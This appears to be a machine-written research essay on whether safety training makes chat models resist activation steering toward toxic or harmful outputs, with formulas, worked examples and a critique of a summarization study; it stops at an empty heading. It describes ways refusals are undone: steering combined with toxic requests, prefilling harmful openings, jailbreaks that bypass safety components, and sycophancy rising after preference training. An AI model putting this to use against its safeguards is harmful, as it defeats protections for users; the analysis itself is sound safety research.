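# Does Safety Training Make Chat Models Resist Steering Toward Harmful Outputs?

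## Steering, safety training and the hypothesis

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. Researchers have used it to shift the sentiment of a summary, the format of an answer and a model's tendency to flatter its user. Most of the models people use are chat models, which developers have trained to answer as assistants and to refuse requests for harmful material. Some researchers suspect that learning to refuse harmful requests may also make a model resist steering toward harmful text.

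In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the summaries of thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries, but it produced toxic wording only at high strengths, where the text was also breaking down. They called this result "likely attributable to the model's safety training". That explanation is reasonable but imprecise, because "resists" could mean that steering fails outright, that it requires more strength, or that it fails for insults but works for bad advice.

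### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It treats an instruction as text to continue (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training, which is all training after next-token pretraining, turns the base model into a chat model (many papers say "instruction-tuned model").

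The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to make example answers more probable. People then rank several of the model's own answers to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The steps after SFT are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

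Few developers publish their whole training process, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did in *Olmo 3*, releasing the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of a model family that went through SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which copied the recipe up to the reinforcement-learning stage, used 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset supplied 10,957 of those examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Ettinger and colleagues list no safety category among their reinforcement-learning prompts, so the explicit refusal training comes from SFT and DPO.

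Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful content. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the supervised version as a weighted sum:

loss = w × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − w) × (loss on normal answers to benign requests)

A larger w puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model somewhat less useful. The preference version trains on pairs of contrasting answers. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model writes several answers to a harmful prompt, and if they include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a training pair with the refusal marked as preferred. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses DPO in the same way, to teach the model which categories of request to refuse.

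Refusal training mostly teaches a model to judge prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show the weakness of this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic, once in neutral wording and once in wording that sounded malicious. o3 answered the first request in full and refused the second. Their replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, bases the reward on the answer. It multiplies helpfulness by safety, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. Two models can therefore both count as safety-trained when one has learned when to decline and the other has learned what to leave out. The difference could matter a good deal for steering, since an experimenter can steer a model toward harm on a prompt that asks for nothing harmful.

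Base models can refuse requests too. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that fixing the first words of a base model's response was enough to bring out distinct patterns of refusal and compliance, which they traced to different kinds of training data. Anyone who compares a base model with its chat version therefore has to measure refusals in both.

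### The steering formula

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the output of all previous layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An experimenter can exploit this by adding a vector of their own partway up the stack, which then reaches all the layers above:

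h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. The usual way to find v is a difference of means. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, take many questions, pair each with an answer that shows a trait and an answer that does not, record the activations h⁺ and h⁻ for the two, and average the differences:

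v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Averaging cancels out details specific to individual questions and keeps the difference between the two kinds of answer. Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into many features, each of which often corresponds to a recognizable concept. The direction of one feature can then serve as v.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, although activations in most steering studies have thousands of dimensions. Suppose two rude sentences have activations (6, 5) and (4, 7), and their polite counterparts have (2, 3) and (2, 1). The differences are (4, 2) and (2, 6), and their mean is the steering vector v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose a new sentence has the activation h = (12, 5). Steering with α = 1 adds v to h, which gives h' = (15, 9) and raises the component along v from 11.2 to 16.2. Steering with α = −1 subtracts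 v instead, which gives (9, 1) and moves the activation toward politeness.

Now take a second model with the same v but larger activations, so that the new sentence has h = (48, 20), of length 52. The same α = 1 is a much gentler push here. The useful number is the relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation:

relative strength = |α| × ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

At α = 1, the ratio is 5/13 (0.38) in the first model and 5/52 (about 0.10) in the second, so the second needs α = 4 to match the first. Someone who compared the two models at α = 1 could easily report that the second resists steering.

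Using the same raw coefficient across models can distort comparisons between them. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the same raw coefficient displaced activations by 0.12 to 0.27 of their length across models of a single family. Raw units, together with a fixed layer and a crude outcome measure, made larger models look easier to steer, and correcting any one of these choices removed the trend. Using the same raw coefficient for a base model and its chat version could also produce a spurious gap between them. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports relative strength beside the raw coefficient, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds it into the formula h' = h + α‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1.

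The added vector tends to be much shorter than the activation. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations had lengths of about 244 to 391 and steering directions had lengths of 33 to 59, so α = 1 added roughly a seventh of the activation's length. According to that paper, adding a vector as long as the activation would have produced degenerate text. The coherent range, meaning the strengths at which the model still writes readable, relevant text, also differs between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which steers with SAE features, used coefficients that worked at one layer but ruined the text when applied two layers later.

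### Why training on text need not cover steering

Steering changes a model's activations directly, without changing the prompt or the weights, and its effect ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector. A prompt also changes activations, but it can produce only the internal states that some text produces. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which affects the response to every later input.

Ordinary safety training gives the model a text prompt and rewards or penalizes its answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that such fine-tuning supervises behavior without directly shaping the model's internal representations, and that some internal states correspond to no real input. In the small example, suppose that no text ever drives the first coordinate above 14. The model then never received feedback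 in the steered state (15, 9), and the training objective does not specify what it should write from there.

There is some evidence that safety behavior can be fragile even near the activation states that occur during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligned but Fragile* that small random changes to weights or activations can substantially weaken it. Developers can train models to behave well despite altered activations. In latent adversarial training, as *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes it, an inner step searches for a bounded change to the activations that produces bad behavior, and an outer step adjusts the weights until the model behaves well despite that change. Standard refusal training has no such inner step, so it does not directly prepare the model for altered activations. This does not show that steering will produce harmful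 outputs, because behavior learned from text may carry over to states that no text produces.

### Three forms of the hypothesis

The **blocking claim** holds that no steering strength in the coherent range makes a safety-trained model produce the harmful output. It is the strongest version of the hypothesis and the easiest to refute. One strength at which the model writes fluent harmful text clearly more often than it does unsteered refutes the claim for that model and that kind of output. Confirming the claim is much harder, because steering often fails for reasons unrelated to safety training. Across forty datasets of traits and opinions, Tan and colleagues found several on which their vectors pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. A failed attempt to steer toward harm counts as resistance only if there is reason to think the vector is effective, for instance because it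 works in the base model.

The weaker **threshold claim** is that safety training raises the steering strength needed to produce harmful output. We would expect this if training lowered the log-odds of such text and steering raised them again. Let s* be the lowest relative strength at which, say, 20 percent of answers are harmful. The claim predicts a higher s* for the chat model than for its base model, so testing it requires both models. An equal or lower s* would refute it. A higher s* might only mean that post-training made the model harder to steer toward anything, so the comparison also needs a harmless target, such as sentiment. If s* is above the range in which output stays coherent, the threshold claim becomes the blocking claim. The toxicity result of Braun and colleagues is close to this case.

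The **coverage claim** is that models resist steering only toward the kinds of output that safety training addressed. The natural test is harmful validation, which means agreeing with or encouraging a user's false or dangerous belief or plan, usually without any request that calls for refusal. Post-training may even make this behavior more likely. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage. The coverage claim fails if a model resists steering toward validation as strongly as steering toward toxic text, or if it resists neither. Testing the claim properly requires knowing what the safety training contained, and for most models only the developer knows. Barolo notes that developers who release a model's weights often don't release the training data.

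### Refusal, harm and coherence

All three claims concern harmful output. Refusals are easiest to count, but a model can stop refusing and write nonsense instead of harmful advice. Suppose a chat model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and only 20 once an experimenter steers it. Of the 80 answers that are not refusals, 60 are word salad, 15 are harmless evasions and five are usable harmful advice. The refusal rate has dropped by 75 points, but the model has given harmful help only five times. When Yuan and colleagues compared their two kinds of safety training, they graded the answers for both safety and helpfulness.

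Harmful validation leads to the opposite error. The user has asked for nothing that calls for refusal, so the refusal rate may be near zero before and after steering while the share of answers that endorse a delusion rises sharply. A study that tracked only refusals would miss this effect.

Coherence needs its own measure because automatic harm scores can be high for gibberish. When Braun and colleagues steered hard toward toxicity, the models often repeated toxic keywords in loops. A toxicity classifier may well rate that text as toxic, even though it isn't a summary. Researchers check coherence in several ways. Braun and colleagues used perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) and a count of repeated words. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions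 about what a good answer to each request should contain, then grade the steered answers against them. Raj limited how much accuracy a steered model could lose on three standard benchmarks, and found that settings within those limits could still damage abilities the benchmarks did not test.

Separate averages for coherence and harmfulness are not quite enough either. If half of a model's steered answers are coherent and half are harmful, all of the harmful answers may be coherent, or none of them may be. The relevant measure is the share of answers that are both coherent and harmful at a stated relative strength, reported with the refusal rate.

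## Why safety training might or might not stop steering

Safety training could make a model harder to steer toward harm in two ways. It could lower the probability of a harmful answer before any steering begins, so that more steering is needed to produce one, or it could reduce the effect of each unit of steering. Only the second changes how the model responds to steering, but either can produce a chat model that stays harmless at steering strengths where its base model does not. We can distinguish the two with a little mathematics.

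### Training as a shift in log-odds

In the final stage of RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model that entered the stage. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π0 the model before this stage and π the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π0's, and β sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

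π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. For a given prompt, substituting π\* into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π\*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, starts from the same optimum, so the result also covers DPO.

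Now divide π\*'s probability for a harmful answer by its probability for a safe one. Z(x) cancels, and what remains is the old ratio times a factor that depends only on the two rewards. If every harmful answer to a prompt earns r_h and every other answer earns r_s, the same factor applies to harmful answers as a group. In terms of log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), training gives

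log-odds after training = log-odds before − Δ, with Δ = (r_s − r_h)/β

The shift Δ doesn't depend on how probable the harmful answer was at the start.

Real rewards mix many qualities. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) split the reward into a sum of terms, one per concept, assuming that the concepts are statistically independent. Each kind of output then gets its own shift, and nothing guarantees that the shift makes a harmful kind harder to reach. This is the coverage claim in mathematical form. If reviewers tended to prefer agreeable answers, Δ for harmful validation could be negative, and training would make that output easier to reach. When they trained a model on the preference data released with Olmo 3, it became easier to jailbreak than the SFT model they started from.

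### Steering as a push on the same scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering also moves log-odds. They assume that the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation, w·h + b, where w holds the weights with which the rest of the network reads the concept. Adding αv to h then adds α(w·v):

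log-odds after steering = log-odds before + aα, with a = w·v

The earlier two-dimensional example had v = (3, 4). If w = (0.18, 0.24), then a = 0.54 + 0.96 = 1.5, so each unit of steering adds 1.5 to the log-odds. This straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve when plotted as a probability.

To test this, they asked chat models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say certain statements, many of which were typical of psychopathy, narcissism or moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, then fitted a formula with four parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The fit was about as good for a Qwen model, a Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Post-training suppresses these traits, so the formula holds for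 some behavior that developers train against. However, each answer was a single word, so the result may not extend to longer outputs, such as a page of harmful advice.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar curve for a simplified language model and check it on eleven real models, some base and some instruction-tuned. A judge model labeled steered completions for traits such as "evil" and "depression", and the share showing the trait mostly followed an S-shape. They also prove that steering inevitably makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with the error growing with the square of α near zero strength.

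### How an unchanged response can look like resistance

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 10% of the time, and safety training cuts this to 0.1%. The log-odds fall from −2.197 to −6.907, so Δ is 4.71. Suppose also that each unit of steering strength adds 1.5 to the log-odds, both before and after training. The model then reaches a 50% rate of harmful answers, where the log-odds are zero, at a strength of 2.197/1.5 = 1.46 before training and 6.907/1.5 = 4.60 after.

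| Steering strength | Harmful answers, untrained model | Harmful answers, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 69% | 2% |
| 3 | 91% | 8% |
| 4 | 98% | 29% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 64% |

One unit of steering multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 4.5 in both models. But someone who sampled fifty answers at strength 2 could easily conclude that safety training blocks steering, because they would expect about 35 harmful answers from the untrained model and one from the trained model. If both models' text breaks down at strength 4, the strength in the last row can't be used, and the trained model's rate of harmful answers never exceeds about 29%. Braun and colleagues' toxicity result, in which toxic wording appeared only as the text broke down, could arise in this way.

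Whether the trained model counts as resistant also depends on the cutoff for harmful answers. It reaches 20% at strength 3.68, inside the coherent range, but does not reach 50% within that range. Heavier training widens the gap further. Halving β doubles Δ, which lowers the unsteered rate to about one in 110,000 and the rate at strength 4 to about 0.4%, which would look like a complete block in most experiments.

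A constant shift therefore predicts the threshold claim, and it also predicts that the trained model needs Δ/a, or 3.14, more units of steering. The trained model needs about three times the strength to reach 50%, which by the square rule does roughly ten times the damage to ordinary prediction, if the rule holds that far from zero.

An experimenter can distinguish a lower starting point from real resistance by plotting the log-odds of a harmful answer against steering strength for both models and comparing the slopes. If the lines are parallel, only the starting point differs. The comparison needs token probabilities or many samples, because the first unit of steering adds only three or four harmful answers per thousand in the trained model.

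### Assumptions that could fail

The formula for π\* describes fully converged training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The formula also doesn't cover SFT, which has no such penalty and supplies much of the refusal training in a recipe like Olmo 3's. π0 is usually the SFT model, so a comparison between a base model and its chat version combines shifts from several training stages.

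None of this affects the worked example much, because any method that lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 10% to 0.1% lowers its log-odds by 4.71. The example depends more on the assumption that this shift stays the same while someone steers the model.

The effect of steering is linear only within a limited range of strengths. Bigelow and colleagues found that at large strengths the answers drifted toward an even split between yes and no, and that steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at extreme strengths a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt, because the final normalization leaves only the steering direction. A model that refuses by recognizing harmful requests could then no longer do so, but it couldn't write a relevant harmful answer either. Before that point, gibberish makes up a growing share of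 the output, which isn't counted in a calculation with only two outcomes. In some of their experiments, punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens at strengths where the trait should have been increasing.

In the example, both models also have the same slope, a, and the same breaking point. If training halved the slope to 0.75, the trained model would reach only 2% at strength 4 and would need a strength of 9.21 to reach 50%. That would be genuine resistance, but the KL derivation doesn't show whether it happens. The derivation specifies how probable each answer should be for each prompt, and many different settings of the weights could produce those probabilities but respond quite differently to an added vector. The remaining arguments are about which of those settings training tends to produce.

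### Safety in the first few tokens

The best-known argument that safety training is fragile is that it changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They also compared chat models with their base models on the same harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

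Even a base model looked safe when its answers began with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with an apology and a refusal. When they instead started a chat model's answers with the beginning of a harmful one, its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over half.

They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful text and then refuse. During reinforcement learning the model practices on its own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalize. Two later papers add reasons related to the training signal. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a base model already keeps refusing once it has started, so training has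 little left to correct at later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger signal because every later prediction depends on them.

Shallow alignment is also evidence that real training does not reach π\*. By the formula, even after a model has written one harmful sentence, the optimum shifts the odds by the same Δ as before, as long as a safe ending is still possible and earns the higher reward. In the worked example, the optimal model's odds of turning back would therefore be 111 times the untrained model's. Shallowly aligned models show little of this shift. They seem to have learned it only in contexts that came up during training, and steering may create another context that training did not cover. If so, the worked example overstates how much protection remains under steering.

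Shallow safety training can still be strong, since a shift of 4.71 at the opening takes just as much strength to cancel there as it would if the training were deeper. Its weakness is that the experimenter has to overcome it only once. If a model instead chose between harm and refusal at three separate points in an answer, with a 29% chance of continuing the harmful answer each time, it would finish about 2% of the time. Real choices within a text aren't independent, because harmful text makes further harmful text more likely, but more chances to turn back should still help.

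Safety training can change more than the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then change to a refusal. This moved the model away from its base model at later tokens too, and often made it more robust to attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before writing a token that records its decision, which spreads the difference from the unaligned model across the assessment instead of concentrating it in a refusal phrase. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through harmful answers, and found that activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on. Ordinary generation made little use of this information, but training methods may be able to build on it.

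### Small changes that act on unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for the safety mechanism in the weights. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and object counted as unsafe, and repeated parts of the analysis on Llama models. Safety training changed the weights only slightly. The change mostly added output in directions that the original weights barely used, and it affected how the model processed unsafe requests but had little effect on safe ones.

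Jailbreaks succeeded when they produced activations that resembled those of safe requests, because the new component then stayed inactive. In the artificial language, the most effective type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against a model trained with DPO, and the least effective succeeded 31.5% of the time. Steering could also keep the component inactive, by directly pushing the activations of a harmful request toward those of a safe one. In harmful validation, the request may look safe from the start, so the component might never activate.

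The size of the weight change is weak evidence by itself, because a small change in the right place can shift log-odds a lot, as the refusal phrases show. The selectivity of the change is more informative because it predicts protection on recognizably unsafe requests and little protection elsewhere.

### Components that compensate for one another

Safety-trained models might resist steering if other components can take over when a vector disables one, since the vector may then achieve little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating (removing the output of) one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) suggests that such compensation is why steering a single attention head failed in one of the models it tested.

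Such self-repair is not very reliable. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Part of the repair came from the final normalization step, which rescales the remaining signal.

A newer study doubts that anything reacts to the damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four chat models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They altered the signal of these neurons in graded steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. The contributions followed a straight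 line:

contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components always counteract the signal, even in the unaltered model. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair to an outside observer.

For steering, this weakens the robustness argument considerably. A linear counterweight cancels a fixed fraction of any push. If a vector's direct effect were 2 log-odds per unit and counterweights removed 0.5, the experimenter would measure a slope of 1.5, which already includes the compensation. The pattern also appeared in the base versions of the four models, so safety training did not create it. Compensation would make a chat model more resistant than its base model only if training strengthened the counterweights. However, the evidence comes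 from a single true-or-false task, and the relationship was linear only for signals of natural size, which strong steering often far exceeds.

### Changes in how the network reads a vector

Training could also change w, the weights that later layers apply to the steered activation. Take w = (0.18, 0.24) and v = (3, 4) again, which give a slope of 1.5. If training changed w to (0.24, −0.18), the slope would be 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, and the base model's vector would have no effect at any strength. This would satisfy the blocking claim, but only for that vector. A new vector computed from the trained model's activations might be (4, −3), which would restore the slope to 1.5. The failure of a base model's vector in the chat model is therefore poor evidence of resistance unless the chat model's own vector also fails.

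Unlike latent adversarial training, ordinary safety training does not directly reduce the slope, but it could do so as a side effect. Jain and colleagues report a similar effect. After safety training, their models' outputs were less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs, especially with DPO. One likely reason is that the trained models respond to nearly all unsafe requests with the same few refusals. The result may not extend to steering at useful strengths, because they tested only very small changes, and made them to the input rather than to activations partway through the network.

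Sensitivity went up on safe inputs. If steering follows the same pattern, a chat model would have a lower slope than its base model on requests for harmful instructions and a higher slope on ordinary conversation, where users share the beliefs and plans that a steered model might endorse.

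## Steering toward toxic text that models were trained to avoid

The most direct support for the hypothesis comes from the summarization study by Braun and colleagues. They used one method to steer the same models toward three harmless traits and toward toxicity, which safety training discourages. The models resisted steering only toward toxicity. However, toxicity also differs from the other traits in other ways, so safety training may not be the reason.

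### The experiment

The thirteen models (four from Llama 3, five from Qwen 3 and four from Gemma 3) had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. They summarized texts from three collections: short messenger-style dialogues, news articles, and scientific papers of about 6,000 tokens each. In most settings a model summarized 250 texts at each of eleven steering strengths from −5 to 5. The prompt contained an instruction to write a summary and no mention of the four traits.

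Automatic measures then scored each summary for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. Two classifiers produced three toxicity scores. Toxic-BERT rated ordinary and severe toxicity, and a more conservative classifier based on the RoBERTa model gave the third score. To assess quality, Braun and colleagues measured fluency, repetition and similarity to reference summaries. They compared their measures of fluency, faithfulness and readability with a judge model's ratings, but did not do this for the toxicity classifiers.

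### Results with steering alone

The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, produced these average scores on news articles:

| Steering strength | Topic (0 to 1) | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

Topic and sentiment scores rise with each increase in steering strength, while toxicity stays at zero until strength 2, where it reaches 0.10. That figure is an average of three scores: 0.27 for ordinary toxicity on Toxic-BERT, 0.04 on the RoBERTa classifier, and 0.00 for severe toxicity. Someone who used only the RoBERTa classifier might conclude that steering had barely worked even at strength 2. The 8-billion-parameter Llama followed the same pattern, with no effect on toxicity below strength 2.

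Toxicity steering also damaged the text at lower strengths than sentiment steering did. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, similarity to the reference summaries held steady up to a strength of 1.5 under sentiment steering but dropped substantially above 1 under toxicity steering, so the summaries lost quality before they became toxic. In one example, the smallest Llama, unsteered, sensibly summarized the figures in an article about British energy bills. At strength 1.5, it accused the national statistics office of exaggerating, added toilet insults, called the article a joke twice and ended with a list of years. At strength 5, it repeated a single swear word.

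Steering toward the harmless traits also made summaries worse. In 25 of the smallest Llama's summaries, human evaluation found nine contradictions of the source when the model was steered toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, compared with four when it was not steered. Steering for readability lowered the estimated US school grade needed to read the smallest Llama's summaries from 12.6 to 10.2 at strength 1, but the grade rose to 11.1 at strength 2. The judge model's fluency score for summaries steered for readability fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.45 at strength 2. Text breaks down at high strength whatever the trait, but with toxicity it broke down at lower strengths and the trait appeared at higher ones, which left almost no strengths at which steering worked.

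Braun and colleagues conclude that safety training "successfully resists generating coherent summaries" with the trait it suppressed. If they are right, the claim that safety training blocks harmful steering would hold for toxic summaries.

### Steering combined with prompting

The conclusion holds only for the neutral prompt. When Braun and colleagues also asked for toxic language in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Llama became much more toxic at moderate steering strengths, without a complete breakdown in text quality. Neither steering nor prompting did this alone, and prompting alone raised the smallest Llama's average toxicity to only 0.01 and generally worked on a small minority of texts. With the two combined, quality still fell more than it did for the other traits, and at higher steering strengths it was unacceptably low.

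This is strong evidence against the blocking claim, at least when the user asks for toxic text. It isn't quite conclusive, because the study averages toxicity and quality separately and doesn't report how many summaries were both toxic and coherent. The threshold claim fits better. The request and the vector each fail alone but succeed together, as the log-odds model predicts if both push toward the same output. With a neutral prompt, only the vector pushes toward toxic text, and the strength it needs is at or beyond the edge of the range where the output stays coherent.

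The results are also compatible with the coverage claim, since steering shifted only the three traits that safety training doesn't cover. But they don't really test it, because the study didn't include a harmful trait that safety training had missed.

The prompting results are arguably better evidence for the role of safety training than the steering results, because the models mostly produced no toxic language even when an explicit request made it part of the task. This may be partly because small models follow instructions badly. Asking the smallest Llama to focus on a topic raised its topic score only from 0.14 to 0.16, and requests for toxic language had more effect on the larger Llama models, which also had safety training. The toxicity scores also can't be used to tell a clean summary from a refusal to write one.

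### The missing base model

Testing the threshold claim requires a base model, but the study doesn't include one. Its appendices compare model sizes, prompts and combinations of the two methods, but every model compared has had safety training, the supposed cause.

In the study, chat models needed more steering to become toxic than to become cheerful, but a base model might show the same gap. Testing base models would have been fairly easy, since the developers of all three families publish base versions of at least some of these models. The prompt also ends with "Summary:", which a base model could continue.

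As a partial substitute, Braun and colleagues include an appendix example in which they steered the energy-bill summary away from toxicity, a direction that safety training gives the model no reason to resist. At strength −1.5, the smallest Llama praised the warmth and generosity of British families in increasingly repetitive sentences, and at −5 it wrote little except the word "and". If the text also collapses when steered toward pleasantness, the collapse can't be a sign of resistance from safety training. It looks more like the general effect that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, in which the output at extreme strengths depends only on the steering direction. However, the example covers only one article and one small model, and it doesn't explain why toxic wording appeared so late.

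A similar failure has occurred in models that never learned to refuse. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied difference-of-means steering to models that generate protein sequences, where "toxic" means that a classifier predicts a poisonous protein. Adding and removing the toxicity vector both lowered predicted toxicity and damaged the quality of the sequences. The paper suggests that steering had pushed the activations outside their normal range instead of controlling toxicity. Protein toxicity is very different from toxic text, but the result shows that a toxicity vector can fail to produce toxicity even without safety training.

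### Toxicity is rare in summaries

People rarely write abusive summaries of news stories or scientific papers. A model could learn this from ordinary text before any safety training, and would then give toxic wording a very low probability in such summaries. Steering would have to overcome that low probability in a base model too.

This explanation rests mainly on a fact reported in the study, that toxicity was negligible to begin with in all three collections. Braun and colleagues attributed the lack of any measurable effect from steering away from toxicity to this floor, but they did not apply the same reasoning to steering toward it. They come closer in their conference slides, where they remark that steering works except for toxicity "(on non-toxic texts)".

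Small steering effects are easier to see in sentiment scores than in toxicity scores. The smallest Llama's unsteered summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so many were already clearly positive or negative, and modest steering changes such a score visibly. A toxicity score that starts near zero can multiply several times and still round to 0.00, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence that steering had no effect at low strengths.

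Rarity could also explain why the combined method succeeded. A request for toxic language marks the summary as unusual, so the model has much less reason to expect polite wording. But rarity doesn't easily explain why the request alone so often failed in models that could follow other requests. I expect that rarity and safety training both contribute, but this is hard to check when all the source texts are polite. Summarizing hostile arguments or abusive forum threads would help, because toxic wording would be common in the source while the safety training stayed the same.

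### Vectors of different length and quality

Braun and colleagues computed the sentiment vector from pairs of single sentences, the toxicity vector from longer passages, the readability vector from pairs of summaries, and the topic vectors from short topic descriptions. Vectors from such different texts may not have similar lengths, so the same coefficient may mean a different relative strength for each trait.

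A difference in length between the toxicity and sentiment vectors could explain either the early drop in quality or the late appearance of toxic wording, but not both. If the toxicity vector were twice as long, toxicity steering at strength 1 would disturb the activations as much as sentiment steering at strength 2, which could explain why quality fell so early. But a longer vector that pointed in the right direction should also produce toxic wording at a lower strength, so correcting for length would make toxicity look even harder to induce. A shorter toxicity vector could explain why toxic wording appeared late, but not why quality fell early.

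A poor toxicity vector could explain both halves of the result, because it would disrupt the text without making it much more toxic. There is some evidence that the vector was at least roughly right, since it produced swear words at high strength and made the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's summaries more negative. Sentiment steering had no comparable effect on toxicity. The vector also had enough data, because its direction had stabilized by about 100 pairs. But a stable direction that favors swear words may not produce fluent, insulting summaries. Other vectors may do better, and persona vectors, which represent character traits such as malice, are an obvious candidate.

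### Harmless behaviors that are hard to steer

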